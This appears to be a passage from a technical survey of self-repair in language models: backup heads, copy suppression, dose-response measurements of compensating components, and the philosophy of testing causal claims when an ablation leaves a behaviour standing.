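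A head can attend to the correct name and still add little to the margin, because its contribution depends on how much more it attends to that name than to the other. If a head gives "Mary" and "John" 30% of its attention each and copies both, it raises both logits but not the margin. If its attention shifts to 40% and 20%, it raises the margin without increasing its total output. Something like this seems to happen in the backups when the name-movers are removed. Their outputs grew by only about 15%, but their combined contribution to the margin tripled, which suggests that they mainly changed which name they copy.

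Ablating the name-movers removes their output from the residual stream, which can shift a later head's attention because its query is computed from that stream. One explanation is that the backup heads read the name-movers' output directly, and that its presence keeps them from favouring the correct name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers read, the backups began to move names. So something written to the stream after the name-movers read it and before the backups do normally stops them from doing this. The experiment doesn't show that this is the name-movers' output, because the transplanted stream also lacks the output of the other heads and MLP layers in between.

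*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tests whether backup heads in the Pythia models respond directly to the loss of the retrieval heads' output. It removes that output only from the input of selected backup heads and leaves it in place for every other component. The backups' contribution barely changes or falls slightly, although it rises when the retrieval heads are fully ablated. Suppressing heads do respond when the same intervention is applied to them. They appear to respond directly to the missing output, while the backups respond to the changes its loss causes in other components.

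Some of the heads labelled as backups can't be reacting to the removal of the name-movers. The backups are spread over the last three layers of GPT-2 small. A backup in the tenth layer runs in parallel with the earliest name-movers, so it never receives any name-mover's output. Its output is the same with or without them, and only the final normalisation can change its contribution to the margin.

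### How much each channel contributes

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* divides repair on the Mary-and-John task into channels. It starts from the direct contribution of the ablated retrieval heads and subtracts everything that offsets the loss:

fall in margin = removed contribution − reduced suppression − response of other components − normalisation

When ten retrieval heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Other components contributed 0.51 of this, reduced suppression contributed 0.32, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14, approximately. With twenty or more heads ablated, reduced suppression was close to its limit, and other components contributed at least twice as much. The same three channels account for the repair in Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer model.

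To compare model sizes, the paper ablated enough retrieval heads in each of six Pythia models to remove roughly 0.8 logits. The values below are in logits, and a negative fall means the margin ended up larger than in the intact model.

| Pythia model | Removed | Reduced suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
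| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models overcorrected slightly, while the two largest restored only about a third of the loss. The paper attributes this difference partly to suppression. In the intact run, the suppressing heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, which leaves much less suppression to release.

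That explanation fits the two ends of the range better than the middle. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost all of the repair came from other heads and none came from suppression. A single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads in the 1B model, while the 12B model needed 34 heads to reach that share. Each size has only one trained model, so some of these differences may be accidents of individual training runs. The overall drop in repair is better supported, because OPT models show a similar pattern when compression damages their retrieval heads.

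Heads can also respond strongly even when the net response is small. In the 12B model, the other heads added only 0.07 in total, but holding the 34 responding heads at their intact outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.30. Backups are still active in large models, and opposing changes elsewhere may cancel much of what they add, though the paper does not test this.

The channels don't match the mechanisms exactly. The suppression column covers only two heads per model, so any other head that suppressed the right name less after the ablation appears under "other heads", and anti-erasure by neurons appears under "MLP layers". The table may therefore understate how much repair comes from reduced suppression.

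### Why training produces compensation

Dropout can't be the whole cause, since the Chinchilla model compensated without it. Training on conversations and instructions isn't the source either, at least for the true/false task, because Ahmad and colleagues found the same units responding in the pretrained versions of all four models.

Some compensation may be a by-product of how the model computes. Rushing and Nanda found that the part due to normalisation is a side effect of the arithmetic, although they had at first assumed that models learned to repair themselves. They add that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and that other cases of repair may also be by-products.

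Copy suppression could be a by-product of something useful in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to get a provisional prediction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average margin rises above its final value partway through and then falls, while in the two largest it is highest at the end. The paper hypothesises that suppression develops to correct this overshoot, which would explain why smaller models tend to have more suppression to release.

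Saved checkpoints from four of the models give some support, since suppression broadly grew and shrank with the overshoot during training. But nobody intervened on the training, so something else could have caused both. The overshoot also depends on the measure. If the correct name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name, the average score peaks at the last layer in every model.

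One proposed explanation for the backup heads is "natural dropout". On ordinary text, a head will sometimes attend to the wrong word or fail to recognise an unusual phrasing. A later head that supplies the missing signal improves the prediction, so training would favour it even if no head were ever deliberately ablated. If this is right, backups should also be active in intact models, and Rushing and Nanda did see backup name-movers moving names on general text. The gradual response in GPT-2 small also fits, because natural failures would often be partial. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would check whether the backups contribute more in intact runs where the name-movers happen to contribute little.

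Rushing and Nanda favour a related idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, several heads could be capable of the same task. The earliest head to detect that the task is needed performs it and writes a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the stream still indicates that the task is needed, so a later head performs it.

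Several observations fit this explanation. The right token's logit builds up over many layers, and models stay fairly accurate without their last layer. Rushing and Nanda also added heads' outputs back to the same heads' inputs. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less the more of its own output it received, as one would expect if that output marks the task as done.

However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda also point out that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, and that some circuits depend on specialised heads with no equivalent in other layers. They suggest that such tasks may be too basic or too demanding for several heads to share. If the retrieval heads' output were itself the signal that the task is complete, hiding it from the backups in the Pythia cut-path experiment should have activated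 them, but it didn't. The hypothesis could still hold if some other component passes the signal on.

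## Does removal switch on a backup or release something already active?

The word "backup" suggests a dormant part, and Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads that way, as components that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the later component already responds to the earlier one's signal in the intact model, usually by counteracting it, and that the ablation only removes that signal. Copy suppression clearly works this way, and they argue that self-repair in general does too.

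Comparing a model before and after an ablation can't settle the dispute. Suppose a component contributes nothing in the intact run and 0.4 after the ablation. Its contribution may have stayed at zero until the signal fell below some level, or it may have risen steadily as the signal weakened. The two cases can be told apart only while part of the signal remains. If the response is steady, a researcher can measure it with small disturbances and predict the compensation before the ablation, but a component that responds only to serious damage will look irrelevant in those tests.

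### Putting every ablation on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues needed a way to remove a signal gradually so they could look between the two endpoints. They gave four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) a true-or-false task in which each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". They kept the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 per model, and measured the margin between the right and wrong answer words.

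The signal they controlled was the activation of the one or two core neurons that carry over half of each model's verdict. A core neuron has one activation on the statement in the prompt (a) and another on its partner (a′), with a midpoint m halfway between them. If a researcher sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

dose = 2 × (m − v) / (a′ − a)

Leaving the neuron alone gives a dose of +1. Setting it to its activation on the partner statement gives −1, and setting it halfway between the two, which favours neither answer, gives 0. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then on the true statement the values 3, 2 and 1 are doses of +1, 0 and −1.

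The usual ablations also have a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose it. For the same invented neuron:

| Ablation | Value set | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean, if the average over all prompts is 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample, from another true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample, from another false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

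Zero ablation pushes the signal on the true statement well past its opposite and doubles the signal on the false one. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or completely reverses it, depending on which prompt supplies the substitute. Each ablation gives both statements the same value, so the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, but it disturbs later components very differently on each prompt.

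Doses vary this much in real models. Mean ablation sometimes gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations, which is very small for some pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of one name-mover head gave doses outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another name-mover head. Uneven doses could explain some of the token-to-token variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't measure the doses in that experiment.

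### What a later component contributes at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to eight doses, from +1 down to −7. At each dose, they replaced one later component's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose. They measured the component's contribution, E, as the resulting fall in the margin. The component supports the right answer if E is positive and works against it if E is negative.

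Between +1 and −1, they found that E roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The first term, own, is what the component contributes at dose 0, from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope, γ, is how much its contribution changes for each unit of the core's signal. If γ is negative, the component is called a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens, which produces compensation. If γ is positive, the component is a relay. It passes the signal on, so it contributes less as the signal weakens, which produces the downstream breakage that Rushing and Nanda described.

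One counterweight is a neuron in Mistral's last layer whose output vector points towards the word "false". For true statements, own is −0.404 and γ is −0.399.

| Dose | E according to the line | E measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.803 | −0.771 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −0.005 | +0.024 |
| −3 | +0.793 | +1.088 |
| −5 | +1.591 | +1.489 |
| −7 | +2.389 | +1.438 |

At dose 0 the line gives −0.404, so removing the core's signal halves the neuron's opposition. The neuron still pushes against whichever answer the core neurons push toward, so it supports the right answer only once they push toward the wrong one, and it doesn't take over the core's function. E overstates how much of the margin the model recovers, because it compares two statements whose core signals both shrink. If the response is linear, the neuron restores half the change in E, or about 0.2 logits at dose 0.

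If the neuron switched on at a threshold, its contribution would instead stay at −0.77 as the dose fell from +1, and would start to rise only when the signal dropped below some level. If that level were below +½, the contribution would still be −0.77 at a dose of +½. The measured value there was within about 0.02 of the line's value, −0.60.

A contribution of zero in the intact model is not evidence of a switch either. For another Mistral neuron, in a middle-to-late layer, own is +0.095 and γ is −0.093. In the intact run the two terms sum to 0.002, so the neuron looks dormant. At dose 0 only the first term remains, and the neuron contributes 0.095. Comparing only these two runs would suggest that ablating the core switched on a backup, although the neuron was already responding to the core's signal in the intact model.

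### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. They did this for 81 "directions", most of them single neurons and the rest parts of the output of an attention head or MLP layer. R² in the table is the share of the variation at the two test doses that the lines account for.

| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at the test doses |
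|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, which shows that they respond to the core but not that the response is linear. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

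The evidence for a straight line comes from the test doses, where the lines missed by a median of 9% of each direction's range. A quadratic through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the true responses curve slightly. This weakens the claim to have found a law, but it matters less for the dispute over whether removal switches on a backup, because a gentle curve has no abrupt change.

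A more serious problem is that each measured point is a mean over hundreds of statement pairs. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the mean would still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require curves for individual prompts.

The experiment also covers only one task and reads the answer from a single token. The researchers picked directions whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", because such directions are easy to interpret. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not hold for a model's components in general. The responses level off, as the Mistral neuron's did, when the core's activations go beyond their natural range, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines past full reversal. The paper is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

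### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, the documented backup heads as a group already supplied 0.57 of the margin before anyone removed the name-movers. They were not dormant, so the measurements don't support the idea that removal switches on a backup, even though the idea of a dormant backup comes largely from this model.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their dose experiment on this circuit. Using 300 pairs of sentences, they shifted the outputs of two of the three name-movers towards the outputs those heads produce when the names in the sentence are swapped. Ten heads of the published circuit are in the last two layers, where they can respond to this change. Seven of them responded almost linearly, with reliable negative slopes.

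The copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied has by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The paper lists five of the other six heads as backup heads. Their slopes range from −0.02 to −0.13 and add up to about a third of the suppressing head's slope.

Two more heads on the paper's list of backups barely responded. The tenth head, the circuit's other negative name-mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers moved the copy-suppressing head along with the name-movers. This suggests that the tenth head had been responding largely through the copy-suppressing head.

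A negative slope here can mean that a component stops opposing the right name, which fits the suppressing head, or that it helps the right name more than before. The backups as a group were already helping, and they help more when the signal weakens because the name-movers stop restraining them. In the equation, own is positive for a backup head that already helps, and it outweighs γ. The backups' combined contribution triples, so "recruitment" is a fair word for this if it means only that the heads come to contribute more.

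The weights suggest that the restraint works through the heads' queries. For each of the ten heads, Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly its query, key and value weights pick up what the name-movers write. Only the query weights predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Queries help determine where a head attends, so this agrees with the earlier evidence that the backups mainly change which name they copy. In the Pythia models, however, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that hiding the retrieval heads' output from the backups did not make them contribute more. Both results could be right, because the slopes in GPT-2 small include effects that pass through other components.

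The count of seven heads depends somewhat on how the analysis is done. Two of the ten heads no longer have a reliable slope when the fit excludes the intact run, and one head in an earlier layer, which the name-movers can't affect, gains one. With a different reference value for the measurement, all ten heads have reliable slopes.

### Layers that oppose each other in ordinary runs

If compensation comes from releasing opposition that was already active, intact models should contain plenty of opposition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a great deal of it between neighbouring layers. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is +1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

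Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between adjacent layers was around −0.2 in five of the seven model families tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. For comparison, two random vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never reach −0.1. The models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

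To check that the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received, from none to double the normal amount. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost in proportion. Among the strongest directions in the output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, deletes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

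When the next layer received none of the earlier layer's output, the similarity sometimes became positive, most strongly in early layers. In those cases, the next layer had stopped opposing the earlier layer's output and was writing some of the missing output itself. Patrawala and colleagues say this may be a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

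This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 and Phi are the two model families that lack it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in both architectures may be the reason, whereas Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes compensation. The pattern also doesn't explain the Mistral counterweight, a neuron in the last layer, at least eleven layers after the core neurons, because the opposition is between adjacent layers and is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model. Cosine similarity also measures directions in the residual stream rather than effects on the answer, so a layer could reverse much of what the previous one wrote without changing any relevant logit. The study does show that later parts of a model routinely oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated.

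### Predicting compensation before the ablation

If a response is already present in the intact model, researchers can estimate it before removing the component. They record the component's activations on matched pairs of prompts, calculate the dose the planned ablation would deliver on each prompt, and use partial doses to measure the slopes of later components. Ahmad and colleagues tried something close to this by leaving out one dose at a time and predicting it from the other four. Their predictions missed by a median of 9% of each direction's range for dose 0 and by about 17% for full reversal, which lay outside the doses used in the fit.

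They also tried to predict the slopes from the weights alone. They compared the vector that a core neuron writes with the vectors that a later component reads, and scored the match against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better matches went with steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The score doesn't give the sign of the slope, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether a component is a counterweight, which would compensate, or a relay, which would break. The score also correlates with how much a component contributes in the intact model about as well as it does with the slope.

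A circuit of several units is harder to predict, because the effects of separate removals don't simply add up. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed both of Mistral's core neurons at once, the opposing directions changed by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In Gemma, the change was slightly less than the sum (0.43 compared with 0.47).

The method would fail for a component that does nothing until the damage is severe. Gong and colleagues proved that such a component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in an intact network, because both can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and no effect when ablated alone. The proof doesn't show that trained models contain such a component. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule it out, and say that finding one would refute their account in that setting. Small doses wouldn't reveal such a component, so the researcher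 would have to remove the main components first and then test what the model had come to depend on.

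## When an ablation leaves the behaviour standing, which assumption is at fault?

Suppose researchers ablate a circuit that they think carries an agent's goal, and the agent keeps pursuing the goal. They could give up their claim about the circuit, or keep it and argue that other components compensated for the loss. Compensation is common enough that they could reasonably suspect it, but they could make the same argument if their claim were false.

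### The Duhem–Quine problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, described the general form of this difficulty in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argued that a hypothesis predicts observations only when combined with other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments and surroundings. If a prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which.

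Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. The result favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that the particle theory's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so a determined physicist could have changed those assumptions and kept the particle theory.

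In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. He first said that an experiment tests the whole of science at once. By 1990, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he had narrowed what is tested to a "critical semantic mass", roughly enough statements to yield an observable prediction.

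For an ablation test of a goal circuit, a handful of statements is enough:

1. Circuit C, and not the rest of the network, carries the goal.
2. The ablation removes C's signal.
3. Nothing else in the network makes up for the loss.
4. The measure tracks the pursuit of the goal.
5. If statements 1 to 4 are all true, the behaviour stops when researchers ablate C.
6. The behaviour does not stop.

At least one of statements 1 to 4 is therefore false, but it need not be statement 1. Someone who blames compensation can consistently reject statement 3 instead.

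The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Duhem's and Quine's followers had made too much of such permissions. A response can be logically possible without being reasonable, he argued, and scientists have other principles of good reasoning that rule many responses out. But according to the encyclopedia, Quine considered those principles open to revision too. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for knowledge in general, because researchers can test most of the assumptions behind an ablation directly. McGrath and colleagues point out that in a network, unlike almost anywhere else, researchers know every causal connection, can intervene as often as they like and can read all the variables at once.

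### Four explanations of one result

In an invented example, a model's score for the goal-directed choice is 3.0. Researchers replace the output of circuit C, and the score falls to 2.7. Another component, E, may or may not be involved, and the normalisation divisor stays fixed. At least four explanations fit:

- Compensation: C supplied 2.0 of the score. E, a later component that had supplied nothing, supplied 1.7 once C was gone.
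- Minor part: C only ever supplied 0.3.
- Parallel redundancy: C supplied 0.3 by its own writing and also sent a signal to a later reader, which adds 2.0 to the score. E sends the reader the same signal, and either signal is enough.
- Leftover signal: C supplied 2.0, but the replacement value still supplied 1.7.

Each explanation predicts different results for further measurements. The last column uses a replacement that researchers have confirmed carries no signal in either direction, a dose of 0 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale.

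| | C's direct contribution in the intact run | Score with C removed and later parts frozen | Score with C and E removed | Score with C at a dose of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Minor part | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Parallel redundancy | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Leftover signal | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

No single measurement distinguishes all four explanations. Freezing the later parts identifies compensation, because it keeps E from rising, but the other three explanations all give 2.7. Checking the dose identifies a leftover signal. Researchers can identify any of the four by measuring C's direct contribution and also removing C and E together, but only if they know about E. If they don't, they can't tell parallel redundancy from a minor part, because the two differ only in the result of removing both.

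Turning C's signal down gradually and watching the score won't reveal compensation if E responds in proportion. At a dose of d, C supplies 2.0 × d, E supplies 1.7 × (1 − d) and the rest of the model supplies 1.0:

score = 1.0 + 2.0d + 1.7(1 − d) = 2.7 + 0.3d

If C is a minor part, it supplies 0.3d and the rest supplies 2.7, so the score is the same at every dose. Researchers have to measure E's own contribution at each dose to see a difference.

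The explanations also have different consequences for the original claim. If later parts compensated, C may well have supplied most of the score in the intact run, as claimed. If C is a minor part, the claim is false. Under parallel redundancy, C and E both carry the signal, so the claim is wrong that the rest of the network doesn't. If the ablation left some signal behind, the researchers haven't yet run the test they intended.

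Real results can be mixtures. C might have supplied 1.5, of which 0.4 remained in the replacement, while contributions elsewhere rose by 0.8. The drop would again be 0.3. The measurements would then fall between the values in the table, and the researchers would have to estimate how much each effect contributed.

If a goal circuit acts only through later components, the first two measurements are little help in judging its importance, because freezing everything after it would keep the score near 3.0 whatever the circuit does. More of the evidence then has to come from joint removals and checked doses.

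### How much compensation does the excuse need?

Anyone who blames compensation is committed to an amount:

share compensated = 1 − (observed loss / claimed contribution)

In the example this is 1 − 0.3/2.0, or 85%. If the researchers had claimed that C supplied the entire score of 3.0, they would need to find 90% compensation. The required compensation rises with the share of the behaviour they attribute to C.

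An 85% recovery is possible but high compared with existing measurements. McGrath and colleagues found 70% recovery in the middle layers of their Chinchilla model, which would have reduced the score to 2.4. The largest Pythia model restored only about a third of the loss, which would have left a score of about 1.7. Gong and colleagues did find that later changes offset about 89% of the loss when they removed the name-movers, but they tested one sentence template in GPT-2 small. An 85% recovery is therefore more plausible for a narrow set of prompts in a small model than for varied behaviour in a large one. It is also more plausible for a single prompt than for an average over thousands, since Rushing and Nanda found that repair of the same head ranged across prompts from almost nothing to more than the whole loss.

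How strongly the result counts against the claim depends on how often such a large recovery happens. Suppose the researchers thought beforehand that C was equally likely to supply 2.0 or 0.3. If C supplies 0.3, they should see a loss of 0.3. If C supplies 2.0, they will see that loss only when compensation reaches about 85%. The result favours 0.3 by about ten to one if compensation that large happens in one case out of ten, but it hardly changes the odds if it happens in nine out of ten. Nobody yet knows how often it happens in goal circuits, because the measurements above concern components that write the answer to the output.

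Sometimes the behaviour survives without any compensation. If the score is a margin between two options, the model picks the goal-directed option whenever the margin is above zero. Removing C's contribution of 2.0 from a margin of 3.0 leaves 1.0, so the choice stays the same even if no other component compensates. Researchers who record only the model's choice might look for backup components that don't exist.

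### When is blaming compensation ad hoc?

Karl Popper held that scientific theories must be open to refutation, and he worried that scientists could protect any theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. Maher's *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses* states Popper's rule that scientists may blame an auxiliary assumption only if they replace it with one that leads to new testable predictions, and that a rescue that leads to none is ad hoc.

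Astronomers made the same kind of rescue twice, with different results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the irregularity. Neither proposal was ad hoc in Popper's sense, because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be, but the second was still wrong.

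The claim that E supplied the missing 1.7 is a prediction of this kind, because it implies that freezing E at its intact output will bring the score down to 1.0 when C is removed. It also implies that E matters little while C is working. "Something must have compensated" is not yet specific enough to test this way. If the researchers remove C with E frozen and the score stays at 2.7, they can no longer explain the result by saying that E compensated, and they shouldn't simply name another component.

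The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought Popper's early view of failed predictions was too strict, though he shared the concern about rescuing theories with empty changes. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) distinguishes changes that add to a theory's predictions from changes that only remove some of them. In one of his examples of the second kind, someone declares that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen anomalous ones. Claiming that C carries the goal, except where removing C has no effect, is much the same.

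The added predictions also have to be ones that a rival explanation doesn't make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that for Lakatos a prediction counts as novel only if neither competing theories nor common knowledge would lead anyone to expect it. It is hardly novel to predict that removing C and E together does more damage than removing C alone, because removing more parts usually does more damage. Predicting a joint loss of 2.0 when the separate losses are 0.3 and zero would be novel, because the minor-part explanation predicts a joint loss of only 0.3.

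The researchers should also choose E using one set of prompts and test their prediction about it on another. In a model with 144 heads, some head's contribution will probably rise after almost any ablation, by chance or for unrelated reasons. If they choose the head whose contribution rose most, that same rise can't test whether the head is compensating.

Lakatos also thought scientists could reasonably keep a theory for some time after it appeared to fail. One of his examples was William Prout's nineteenth-century theory that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. This contradicts Prout only if the chlorine was a single pure element, which chemists inferred because they had applied every purification procedure they knew. The measurement was accurate, but the chlorine was a mixture of isotopes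 with weights close to 35 and 37, which those procedures couldn't separate. Statement 2 plays a similar role in an ablation test, since researchers often infer that a signal is gone merely because they applied a standard ablation.

When two assumptions conflict and nobody knows which is wrong, Lakatos proposed replacing each in turn, then possibly both, and keeping the version that leads to the most new predictions that turn out to be true. For a goal circuit, one version would be that C carries the goal and E takes over when C is ablated. Another might be that a different circuit, D, carries the goal. Each implies experiments that the other doesn't, and both are more useful than an open-ended defence of C. That defence becomes hard to justify when each new failure is explained by another backup that nobody predicted or confirms.

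### When ablation ends a behaviour for the wrong reason

A successful prediction depends on the same kind of assumptions. If removing C had lowered the score from 3.0 to 0.5, researchers might conclude that C supplied 2.5. But C could have supplied only 0.5, while the value put in its place caused a later component to lower the score by another 2.0. Li and Janson attribute much of the damage from ordinary ablations to false information carried by such replacement values. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by freezing the later components, since removing C then lowers the score to 0.5 if C supplied 2.5, but only to 2.5 if C supplied 0.5.

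Freezing doesn't help when C supplies something the behaviour needs other than the goal, such as the position of the walls. Giving C the signal for a different location is a better test here, because damage can easily stop an agent from arriving but would rarely make it travel efficiently to the new location.

Compensation and breakage can also occur together and cancel out. Suppose C contributes 2.0 to the score. If, when C is ablated, one later component contributes 0.8 more and another contributes 0.8 less because it depended on C, the score falls by exactly 2.0. The researchers would measure C's contribution correctly, even though they wrongly assumed that nothing else changed.

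McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are also more likely to withstand ablation. If so, choosing circuits solely by how much damage their removal does would tend to miss some of the components that matter most and select others on which many unrelated abilities depend.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Ablation applies an old philosophical test for causes to neural networks. In 1973 David Lewis defined one event as causally dependent on a second if the first occurs when the second does and would not have occurred without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this approach without paying enough attention to its known problems.

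In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would shatter it. Philosophers call the shattering overdetermined if both rocks hit at the same moment. If Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there, her throw preempts his. In both versions the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under the simple test. That seems wrong, most obviously when only her rock hit the bottle.

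Lewis later said that dependence is enough for causation but not required, and also counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the effect. In 2000 he also allowed causes to influence how or when an effect occurs, not only whether it does. That idea suits a network's score, which can fall a little without the behaviour ending. But if ablating C lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.7, C counts as a cause whether it supplied 2.0 or 0.3, so we can't use this version to determine how much C contributed.

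Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory handles preemption by asking what would have happened with some other facts held fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Researchers apply the same reasoning when they freeze E at its intact output and then remove C. McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's work to decide whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact network or the one that compensated after the ablation.

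Holding actual facts in place doesn't help when both rocks hit, because Billy's rock would still break the bottle if only the other throw were removed. Both throws have to be removed, just as researchers have to remove both C and E to detect parallel redundancy. The boundary between preemption and overdetermination is disputed, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that the Halpern–Pearl theory draws it in the wrong place in some examples.

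Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which the backup contributes nothing while the main cause is working. This fits some of the evidence, but the backups in GPT-2 small were already contributing before anyone removed the name-movers. Mueller also says that single ablations will find the preempting cause and miss only its backup. That holds if the backup falls well short of replacing the main component's effect, or if the researchers measure direct effects. If the backup replaces nearly all of that effect, removing the main component changes the output very little, and a search by total effect can miss both.

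The rocks example fits copy suppression and other counterweights less well, because no second cause takes over. Mueller's hiker example is closer. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. Yet the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. Each step depends on the one before, but the outcome doesn't depend on the first step. In a network, a component can likewise drive a later counterweight that affects the score. Removing the component can still leave the score almost unchanged, because its signal and the counterweight's opposition to it disappear together.

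Researchers who trace a goal circuit one link at a time therefore can't assume that its first link affects the behaviour, and they shouldn't discard every link that has no measurable effect on the output. Mueller studied how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. A published circuit for this task included a feature that represents "the next item" but none of that feature's inputs, so it didn't show how the model computed the feature. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what affects that feature's activation. The new circuit had early features for particular numbers, which led to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The original search, which looked for effects on the final prediction, had left these steps out.

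It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated a real case, although other work showed that it is possible and that redundancy in general is common. Usually, several causes add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. Exceptions would be hard to find, however, and may not be random. If models store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, single ablations will keep missing those kinds.

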